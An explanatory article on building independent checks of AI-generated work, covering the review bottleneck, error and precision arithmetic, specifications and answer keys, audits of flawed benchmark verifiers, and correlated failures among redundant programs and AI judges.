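# Independent checking of AI work: how to build it so that people know what to rely on and where to look

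## Why AI work needs a separate check, and what a check consists of

Independent checking of AI work means using something other than the AI system that produced the work to examine it before anyone relies on it. The work might be computer code, a report, data copied out of documents, or a mathematical proof. The generator is the system that did the work. A checker is anything that examines the work afterwards, whether an ordinary program or a second AI model. The human reviewer reads the parts sent to them and decides what to do. Engineers have long assigned verification to people who did not design what is being tested. This practice matters more with AI because generators now produce work much faster than people can read it.

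### Output and the capacity to review it

The imbalance is easiest to see in software, because software companies log every change and review. Developers submit work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally inspects before they become part of the main program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

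The most detailed record of what happens to review comes from one mid-sized company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It used logs to identify when each developer first used AI tools, then compared their monthly output before and after that date, relative to colleagues in the same calendar month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes about a 1.46-fold increase to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused.

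Review did not keep pace with total volume, which grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

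It is harder to tell whether the software got worse. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a slower one, because these measures miss undetected defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is also a weaker measure of quality once the review before merging has become lenient or automatic. The review figures are simple trends at a single AI-friendly firm with uncapped tool budgets, so they do not establish how AI adoption affects review in general.

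Other firms have responded differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from 718 firms and found that after they adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from a November update of their paper, which covers 655 firms. Pull requests rose 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%, but the number of resolved issues rose only 13.7%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. At these firms people kept reviewing the work, and it waited longer for approval, whereas at the company that He and colleagues studied much of the work bypassed human review. Woodruff reasonably cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

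Reviewers' attention can also decline while the share of changes they review stays the same. In pull requests from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that humans still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use.

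Evidence from outside software is more anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, which draws on a panel discussion with people from industry, reports that a generator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Drafting once took about 80% of the total effort and reviewing 20%, and Tate and Yang estimate that the split is now roughly reversed.

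Checking can be expensive even when it is automated. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from AI-written misinformation, compares the cost of writing an article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. An article written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents to generate and 17.89 cents to check, about 13 times as much. For the cheapest writing models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

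### Why neither reading everything nor trusting everything works

Martin Monperrus sums up the case against reading everything with the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". By this argument, overloaded reviewers slow the work down and also start to approve what they have not read. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fit that description, but the longer and more heavily commented reviews in Chen and Stratton's sample suggest that this outcome is not inevitable.

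The mismatch in speed does not justify Monperrus's conclusion that AI should do all of the reviewing as well as all of the writing. A person can't read all of 1,000 items, but could still read the 130 that most deserve it. Some evidence also suggests that adding AI review does not relieve people on its own. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The strategies that developers rated most useful included pointing reviewers at the concerns that matter most. These are self-reports, and a missing correlation is weak evidence about cause, but they give little support to the idea that adding a second AI model is enough.

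Trusting all AI work fails because work can pass the available tests and still be unfit for use. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems that scores an AI system's patches by running tests on them. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those scores with the judgement of project maintainers, who would have rejected many of the passing patches. Maintainers are strict with everyone, and the baseline merge rate for the comparison was 68%. The paper also suggests that better prompting could remove many of the problems, so the result is about how much a passed test proves and doesn't set a limit on what AI can do. Even so, firms are likely to use AI work unchecked by default. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying it, which gives firms a reason to deploy unverified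 work and let hidden risks build up.

A common compromise is to read a few items and accept the whole if they look fine. When errors are rare, this proves very little. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how little. Take a report with 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer who checks 5 claims at random and never misjudges one. The probability that all 5 are among the true claims is

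(35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.76,

so the faulty report passes about three times in four. Now suppose that half of all such reports are entirely correct and half contain two false claims. Every correct report passes, and so do 76% of the faulty ones. The probability that a report is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.57.

The check has raised the reader's confidence from 50% to 57%. Under the same assumptions, a reader who wants 80% confidence after a pass needs 5 claims checked in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. Padding a report with true statements makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence. The evidence is weaker still if the reviewer sometimes overlooks a false claim.

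### The stages of a check

In a workable system, machines examine every item, people look where they are most likely to find errors, and a random sample is used to estimate how many errors were missed. An item is the unit that someone judges right or wrong, such as one claim, one field or one code change. The work passes through six stages.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
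| 1. Define errors | The task and the use someone will make of the result | A specification (a statement of what the work should do or contain), a division into items, and a rule for calling an item wrong |
| 2. Check | The items and the specification | Findings, each of them one reported problem tied to an item |
| 3. Score confidence | The findings, and the checker's past record | A probability of error for each item |
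| 4. Route to people | Those probabilities, and the hours that reviewers have | A list of items to read, and a remainder that nobody will read |
| 5. Sample the remainder | The unread items | An estimate of how many are wrong, with a margin of uncertainty |
| 6. Report | The findings, the reviewers' decisions and the estimate | A record that others can verify and a reader can act on |

The second stage usually combines two kinds of checker. A program check, such as a test or a recalculation, is code that gives the same result every time it runs on the same work. An AI reviewer is a model that reads the work and reports problems. It can answer questions that no program can, but it makes mistakes of its own. The third stage depends on calibration, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the items the system gives a 20% chance of error are wrong.

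The order of the stages matters because a fault in an early stage undermines the later ones. If the first stage doesn't specify whether a rounded figure counts as an error, two checkers can disagree about an item without either making a mistake, and no later stage can meaningfully measure how often they are right.

### The basic measures, on 1,000 items

Suppose an AI writes a report with 1,000 factual claims, 50 of which are wrong. A checker reviews every claim and flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones.

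| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really wrong, here 35 of 130, or 27%. Almost three flags in four are mistaken despite the 10% false-alarm rate, because correct items outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with precision and take a rate of 10% to mean that nine flags in ten are right.

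The residual error rate is the share of items still wrong after all checking and review. If the human reviewer reads the 130 flagged claims and corrects all 35 errors in them, 15 errors remain among the 1,000 claims, a rate of 1.5%. Those 15 are all among the 870 claims that nobody read, where the rate is 1.7%. The residual error rate depends on the reviewer as well as the checker. If the reviewer recognizes only 28 of the 35 errors and misses the other 7, 22 errors remain and the rate is 2.2%.

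Even this mediocre checker saves a lot of reading. The 13% of claims that the reviewer reads contain 70% of the errors. A random sample of 130 claims would contain 6 or 7 errors on average, instead of 35.

The saving shrinks as the generator makes fewer errors. In the next table, the checker still has 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, and only the number of errors in the work changes.

| Wrong items in 1,000 | Flagged items | Flagged items that are wrong | Precision | Error rate among unflagged items |
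|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 140 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 130 | 35 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 112 | 14 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 106 | 7 | 6.6% | 0.3% |

With 50 errors in 1,000 items, the reviewer reads about four flagged items for each real error found. With 10 errors, the reviewer reads about fifteen, even though the checker is no worse. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is wrong by the checker's recall divided by its false-alarm rate, here 0.70 / 0.10 = 7. With 50 errors, the odds before the check are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, so a flag raises them to 7 to 19, which is a precision of 7/26, or 27%. With 10 errors, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same flag raises them only to 7 to 99. To bring precision back to 27% without losing recall, the checker's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 1.9%.

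The same arithmetic applies to items without a flag. The check leaves 30% of wrong items and 90% of correct items unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of error by 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. That is modest reassurance, and the error rate among unflagged items is low mostly because the generator was already right 95% of the time.

In practice, nobody starts with the column totals. A reviewer who has read the 130 flagged claims and found 35 wrong knows the precision but not the recall, because recall also depends on errors that nobody has seen. The reviewer can't tell from the flagged claims whether the report contains 50 errors, which would make 1.7% of the unread claims wrong, or 200, which would make 19% of them wrong.

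A human reviewer therefore needs the system to show where to look and to estimate how much of the rest is likely to be wrong. A ranked list of suspicious items only shows where to look. Without the estimate, a reader can easily develop automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output and missing errors it does not flag, and treat the 870 unflagged claims as correct. An error rate of 1.7% may be acceptable for a background survey. But if someone bases a decision on 100 of those claims all being true, the chance that they all are is only about 18%, assuming errors are independent.

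## Deciding what counts as an error

A checker can only compare work with a standard. If the standard is wrong, even a checker that applies it perfectly will give wrong verdicts, and every later stage will build on them. If the standard is too strict, the checker rejects correct work, which wastes reviewers' time but tends to come to light because someone looks at the rejected item and objects. If it is too lenient, the checker accepts wrong work, which is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look at what passed.

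Setting a standard takes four steps: splitting the work into items, writing the specification, building the answer key (the correct answers or tests used for scoring), and marking what the specification leaves open.

### Splitting the work into items

A good item is small enough for a reviewer to judge it right or wrong without first judging the rest of the work. Take this passage from an invented report on a city's bicycle-sharing scheme:

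> Riders made 1.2 million trips in 2025, up 20% from 1.0 million in 2024, mainly because the city added 40 docking stations. The scheme is now the largest in the region.

Its two sentences contain six claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What the specification must fix first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Riders made 1.2 million trips in 2025 | The operator's trip records for 2025 | Whether a bicycle returned within a minute counts as a trip |
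| 2. Riders made 1.0 million trips in 2024 | The trip records for 2024 | Whether the same definition applies to both years |
| 3. Trips rose by 20% | A recalculation from the two totals | Whether to use exact or rounded totals |
| 4. The city added 40 docking stations | Lists of stations at the start and end of 2025 | Whether closures reduce the count |
| 5. The new stations were the main cause of the rise | Trips at new and old stations, and data on prices, weather and other possible causes | How strong the evidence of a cause must be |
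| 6. The scheme is the largest in the region | Figures for the region's other schemes | Which region, and whether "largest" refers to trips, bicycles or stations |

The rounding question in the third row can matter a lot. Totals that round to 1.2 and 1.0 million could be as close as 1.15 and 1.05 million or as far apart as 1.25 and 0.95 million, so the true rise could be from about 10% to 32%. A program that recalculates the percentage from the rounded figures in the text will pass "20%" in all of these cases.

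If the passage were checked as a single item, any of six faults would make it wrong, and the reviewer wouldn't know where to look. But splitting it can also drop a claim. A list of only the figures would leave out the fifth claim, which rests on the word "because" and is the hardest to support.

Some items depend on others. If the 2024 total was really 1.1 million, the second and third claims are both wrong, though the writer made only one mistake. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One agent, running GLM 5.3, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error spread through the rest. It makes sense to record each false item, since a reader might rely on any of them. It also makes sense to link them to their common cause, so that whoever repairs the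 work knows one correction will fix them all.

Checking a list of claims also can't show what the work left out. If the operator halved its prices in 2025, the first four claims could all be true and the passage would still be misleading. The specification therefore needs items for required content, such as "the report mentions any change in price".

### Writing the specification

Each requirement needs evidence that the checker will have. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule in a system where one AI agent writes the program that will judge other agents' attempts at a task. Before writing any check, that agent receives a list of the evidence the program will have. If nothing on the list can settle a requirement, the agent must declare it unchecked rather than invent a substitute. If a database record and the conversation both bear on a requirement, the record takes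 precedence, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

Many requirements never appear in the task description because people in the field take them for granted. In one airline task that Zhang and colleagues describe, a silver member asks for a basic-economy ticket with all the free baggage she is entitled to, which is one bag under airline policy. An AI agent that had not seen the policy wrote a checking program that counted only zero free bags as correct, so it rejected a correct booking. When the same agent could search a library of domain rules, it found one that ties the allowance to membership, and its new program accepted the booking. The person who will use the work is usually the easiest source of such rules, so it helps to ask that person what would make them send it back.

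### Building and testing the answer key

An answer key needs a good rule for deciding which answers match it, because without one even a correct key can produce wrong verdicts. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark question about the tension in a rope. The key had √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). These are the same quantity, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and scored the answer zero.

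People can test a key by using it to score work whose correctness they already know. Zhang and colleagues make two kinds of variant from a reference solution. A near-miss omits one step or shifts one value, and the key must reject it. An equivalent adds something harmless, such as an extra look-up, and the key must accept it. They also delete checks one at a time to see whether any variant exposes the gap. They repeat every run three times and have a person decide each unexpected verdict. For the bicycle report, "41 docking stations" would be a near-miss and "a fifth more trips" an equivalent.

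Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, ask the people who write the key to do something similar by hand. Each programming task's writer first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer, trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and then writes a valid solution that looks different from the expected one.

Such tests matter even more when an AI model writes the standard. Zhang and colleagues' system wrote programs to check work on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. These programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and most of the others were correct but wrongly rejected.

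### How often official standards are wrong

Published benchmarks should have better standards than most organizations have the resources to develop, since their authors expect outsiders to inspect them. Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. A verifier is the program or AI judge that decides whether an attempt passes. They counted a defect only after running an attempt that the verifier misjudged.

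| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What the verifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service for an airline and a bank | 57 of 146 (39%) | Accepted a near-miss (33 tasks), or passed an agent that did nothing when comparing databases (24 tasks) |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 36 of 106 (34%) | Gave full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional computer work | 27 of 82 (33%) | Accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one |
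| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 6 of 33 (18%) | Accepted a corrupted output |
| MCP-Atlas | Questions that require software tools | 72 of 500 (14%) | Changed its verdict on identical input |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 3 of 39 (8%) | Accepted a corrupted output |

The figures for Terminal-Bench and TB-Science leave out 33 and 31 tasks that did not run properly in the audit.

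Some verifiers have obvious defects. One verifier in Agents' Last Exam passed a survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times, because it only searched the analysis script for certain text patterns. The verifier for MCP-Atlas is an AI judge instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, but on 100 tasks it rejected values that were 4% off, and on 40 it accepted values that were 6% off.

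A defect shows that some wrong attempt would pass or some correct one would fail, but real agents may seldom produce that attempt, so these percentages don't mean that a third of published scores are wrong. The rates also depend on how hard the auditors looked. The corrupted outputs for Terminal-Bench and TB-Science came from generic edits, such as emptying a file, which are less likely to expose a verifier's flaws than attempts designed around its code. The lower rates for those benchmarks may therefore understate their defects.

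Expert review beforehand does not prevent such defects. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. That is about 82 problems, so about 16% of the benchmark is flawed even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

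The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so valid solutions failed as soon as the tests started. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

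OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after another audit suggested that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Human engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a process that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement found 200. The two differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted process.

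Audits differ on whether standards are usually too strict or too lenient, probably because they covered different cases. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model kept failing, which are likely to reveal overly strict tests but not lenient ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately tried wrong attempts. Of the 158 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that survived an attempt to refute them, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. An organization that re-examines only failures will keep finding reasons to raise the generator's score, so it should also re-examine a sample of what passed.

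Even answers written by leading experts can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues got their problems and solutions from specialists, and at first they marked several answers from GPT-6 Astra, the best-performing model, as wrong. They took these cases back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all the disputed answers proved right, and the model scored 49 out of 50. The remaining failure is debatable, because the expected solution departs somewhat from the wording of the question.

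Wrong keys become a bigger problem as generators improve. Let *e* be the generator's true error rate and *k* the share of wrong entries in the key. If the key's errors fall at random and two wrong answers never match, the share of items marked wrong is

e + k(1 − e),

and the share of those that are really errors in the key is

k(1 − e) / (e + k(1 − e)).

Suppose 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. If the generator makes errors in 5% of items, mistakes in the key account for 28% of the apparent errors. If the generator's error rate falls to 1%, they account for 66%. As models improve, a key that was once good enough can therefore become the main source of apparent errors.

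Ansari and colleagues found an extreme example of this. Physicists examined 308 cases from six benchmarks, most of them answers that graders had marked wrong. They blamed the question or the reference solution in 194, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. These figures don't show how common bad questions are, because for four of the benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions that a strong model had failed on every attempt. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter physics, gives a better idea because they examined every question. They had to repair 29 and discard one.

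A bad answer key can also hide differences between systems. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic, and found that about 42% of the reference translations in each were wrong. Gemma 4's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points on the original version of FOLIO (50.9% to 48.4%) to 12.7 points on the corrected version (74.2% to 61.5%). The models also received a corrected vocabulary for the second test, so the key may not account for the whole change.

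### Work that passes and is still unacceptable

Even an answer key without mistakes may measure the wrong thing. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing SWE-bench patches they saw. Some of those rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to try to measure acceptability directly. Lu and colleagues had maintainers of open-source projects write down what would make them merge a change, which took more than 40 hours per task. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers and non-blockers. Failing any blocker rules a change out, while failing a non-blocker only lowers its score. Tests check the criteria they can, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another AI model can adapt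 a test to the names a solution uses.

It is hard to say whether such a failure is an error. In one of the tasks, a function, `LOG_WARNING`, had to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same either way, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Under the maintainer's criteria this is a blocker, even though the task description has no explicit rule about long warnings.

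OpenAI's auditors count a test as defective if it enforces an unstated implementation detail. Lu and colleagues think a capable programmer should infer from the project what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would. OpenAI's auditors also allowed for this, separating ambiguity that nearby code and project conventions could resolve from requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred. The disagreement matters for a benchmark, which has to be fair to the model. A checker, however, should report any change the maintainer can't merge, even if the generator couldn't have known about the problem. The unwritten rule then belongs in the specification, so that the generator has it next time.

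The choice of standard can also change how systems rank. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added stricter requirements for correctness and design and put more weight on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to last among the six models compared. The new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, so the stricter standard accounts for only part of the drop in scores.

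Acceptability has its own weakness, because people apply it inconsistently. The SWE-bench maintainers' baseline approval rate was 68% for human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. If a specification requires work to be "acceptable to the maintainer", different maintainers will reach different verdicts unless they first write down what would make them reject the work.

### When the specification does not settle a case

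Some items will have more than one defensible answer, however careful the specification. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences they examined to be ambiguous in this way. They let their AI reviewer answer "yes", "no" or "?", because a yes or no would force it to reject a legitimate reading or pick one arbitrarily. Their "?" also covers cases where the model is unsure. A working system should label ambiguity and doubt separately, since more evidence can resolve a checker's doubt but only a decision about the requirement can resolve an ambiguity. A third label, "unchecked", is for cases where the requirement is clear but the available evidence can't show whether it has been met.

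An open item should go to the person who decides what the work is for, as a question about the requirement. Asking "Is this answer wrong?" invites that person to guess. One problem in Ansari and colleagues' audit required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two standard conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The useful question is "Which convention do you want?", together with the result under each. For the bicycle report, it would be "Should growth rates use exact totals? If so, the figure is 12%, and the report has 20%."

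An item that depends on an undecided question counts as neither right nor wrong until the question is answered. Suppose that 920 of 1,000 items are correct, 50 are wrong and 30 are open. The report should list 50 errors and 30 open items, and note that the final error rate will be between 5%, if all the open items turn out to be correct, and 8%, if they all turn out to be wrong. One decision often settles many items, so the system should group open items by the question they raise.

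The label for ambiguous cases needs a strict test, or checkers will use it for anything difficult. A checker should first search the surrounding material, as OpenAI's auditors did, in case an existing convention gives the answer. It should then have to write out at least two readings, explain why each is defensible, and show that they lead to different verdicts. Some disagreement will remain even then. In 10% of cases in one dataset and 13% in the other, Brunello and colleagues' two annotators, working independently, disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous.

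Once the person has decided, the decision goes into the specification with a date and a reason, and the checker runs again on every item the decision affects, including those that had already passed. The date matters because it is easy to excuse a wrong answer by changing the standard after seeing it. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two questions had left conventions open, and they widened the answer key to allow the agents' choices. The change was reasonable, and they disclosed it, so readers can judge it for themselves.

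## Why separate checkers make the same mistakes

Errors that get past one checker tend to get past another too. If two checkers each missed 30% of errors and their misses were unrelated, only 9% of errors would get past both, but in practice the share is usually larger. Engineers met this problem long before AI, when they tried to make aircraft and reactor software safer by having several teams write the same program.

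### Why working separately is not enough

In N-version programming, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out at different times. Programs fail because of mistakes in their design, not wear, and different people can make the same mistake.

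Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model of this. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

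P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the chance that one program fails. People who multiply two failure rates get the square of that mean, which leaves out the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications.

Suppose the difficulty is 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. In fact, both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times as many. This happens even though neither team influenced the other. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second program has a 50% chance of failing on it, not 5%.

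Even programs that rarely fail have this problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

The same model shows when a majority vote helps. The next table gives the chance that most voters are wrong about an input, for inputs of different difficulty.

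| Difficulty of the input | One voter | Three voters | Nine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

Extra voters help on inputs that fewer than half of the possible programs get wrong, and they hurt on inputs that more than half get wrong. As the number of voters grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs that more than half of the possible programs get wrong, plus half the share that exactly half get wrong. Adding voters can therefore make a system worse, as in one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, where the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises with more.

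All of this assumes that the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each input then has two difficulties, one for each method, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ₁ × mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

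Two programs built by different methods fail together less often than two independent programs would if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is possible because the covariance between the two methods' difficulty across inputs can be negative, while the variance of a single method's difficulty can't.

The formula also applies to checkers, with θ as the chance that a method misses a particular error. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied it to data from an experiment with two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. The counted results came from 27 students who looked for faults by reading the code and 36 who did so by testing it. In one program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers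 and 81% of the readers missed another. On average, readers missed 44% of that program's faults and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7% of the faults. Under the formula, they would miss 17.9%, and two readers would miss 25.3%.

In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair did slightly worse than independence would predict (19.9% against 19.4%). No pairs actually worked together, so these joint figures are calculated from the share of people who missed each fault, assuming that a reader and a tester miss any given fault independently. With only 16 faults, the experiment shows that better-than-independent checking is possible but not how common it is.

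### Separately written programs with the same faults

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

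Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the task required. Others overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already gone through debugging in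 an earlier experiment. They suggest, as one explanation, that compilers and tests catch one-off slips, so the faults that survive are disproportionately misconceptions that many people share.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked each model for one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

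One mistake accounts for 419 of those 429 inputs. Two of the launch conditions require the program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle can be far larger than the second when the points form a long, flat triangle. The paper's counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs have this fault. It occurs in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models, although the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial test had no failures afterwards. An ambiguity in the specification explains a smaller shared fault.

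The excess over chance is even clearer within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs also failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than 3 would be expected if their failures were independent. The expected number for all 48 programs is as high as 115 mainly because one of them failed on 10,469 inputs, which creates many chance overlaps.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 groups of three programs, counting a group as failing whenever at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

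Most of this gain came from failures that the programs did not share. The counts imply that about 157 of the average program's 387 failures came from the circle fault and 230 from other faults, mostly those of the one very poor program. Voting eliminated almost all of the 230, since a program that fails alone is outvoted, but it only reduced the 157 failures from the circle fault to 131.

The students' programs show a similar benefit. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), groups of three were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

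### Nine AI judges and about two votes

AI models that judge other work make errors much more often than these programs, and their errors overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

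For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over all pairs of judges was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance by n. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, averaging them multiplies the variance by only (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, so they reduce noise as much as the number of independent judges that the formula gives. For Kohli's panel this is

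9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

Five of these judges provide 1.96 effective votes on average. At the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise that above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

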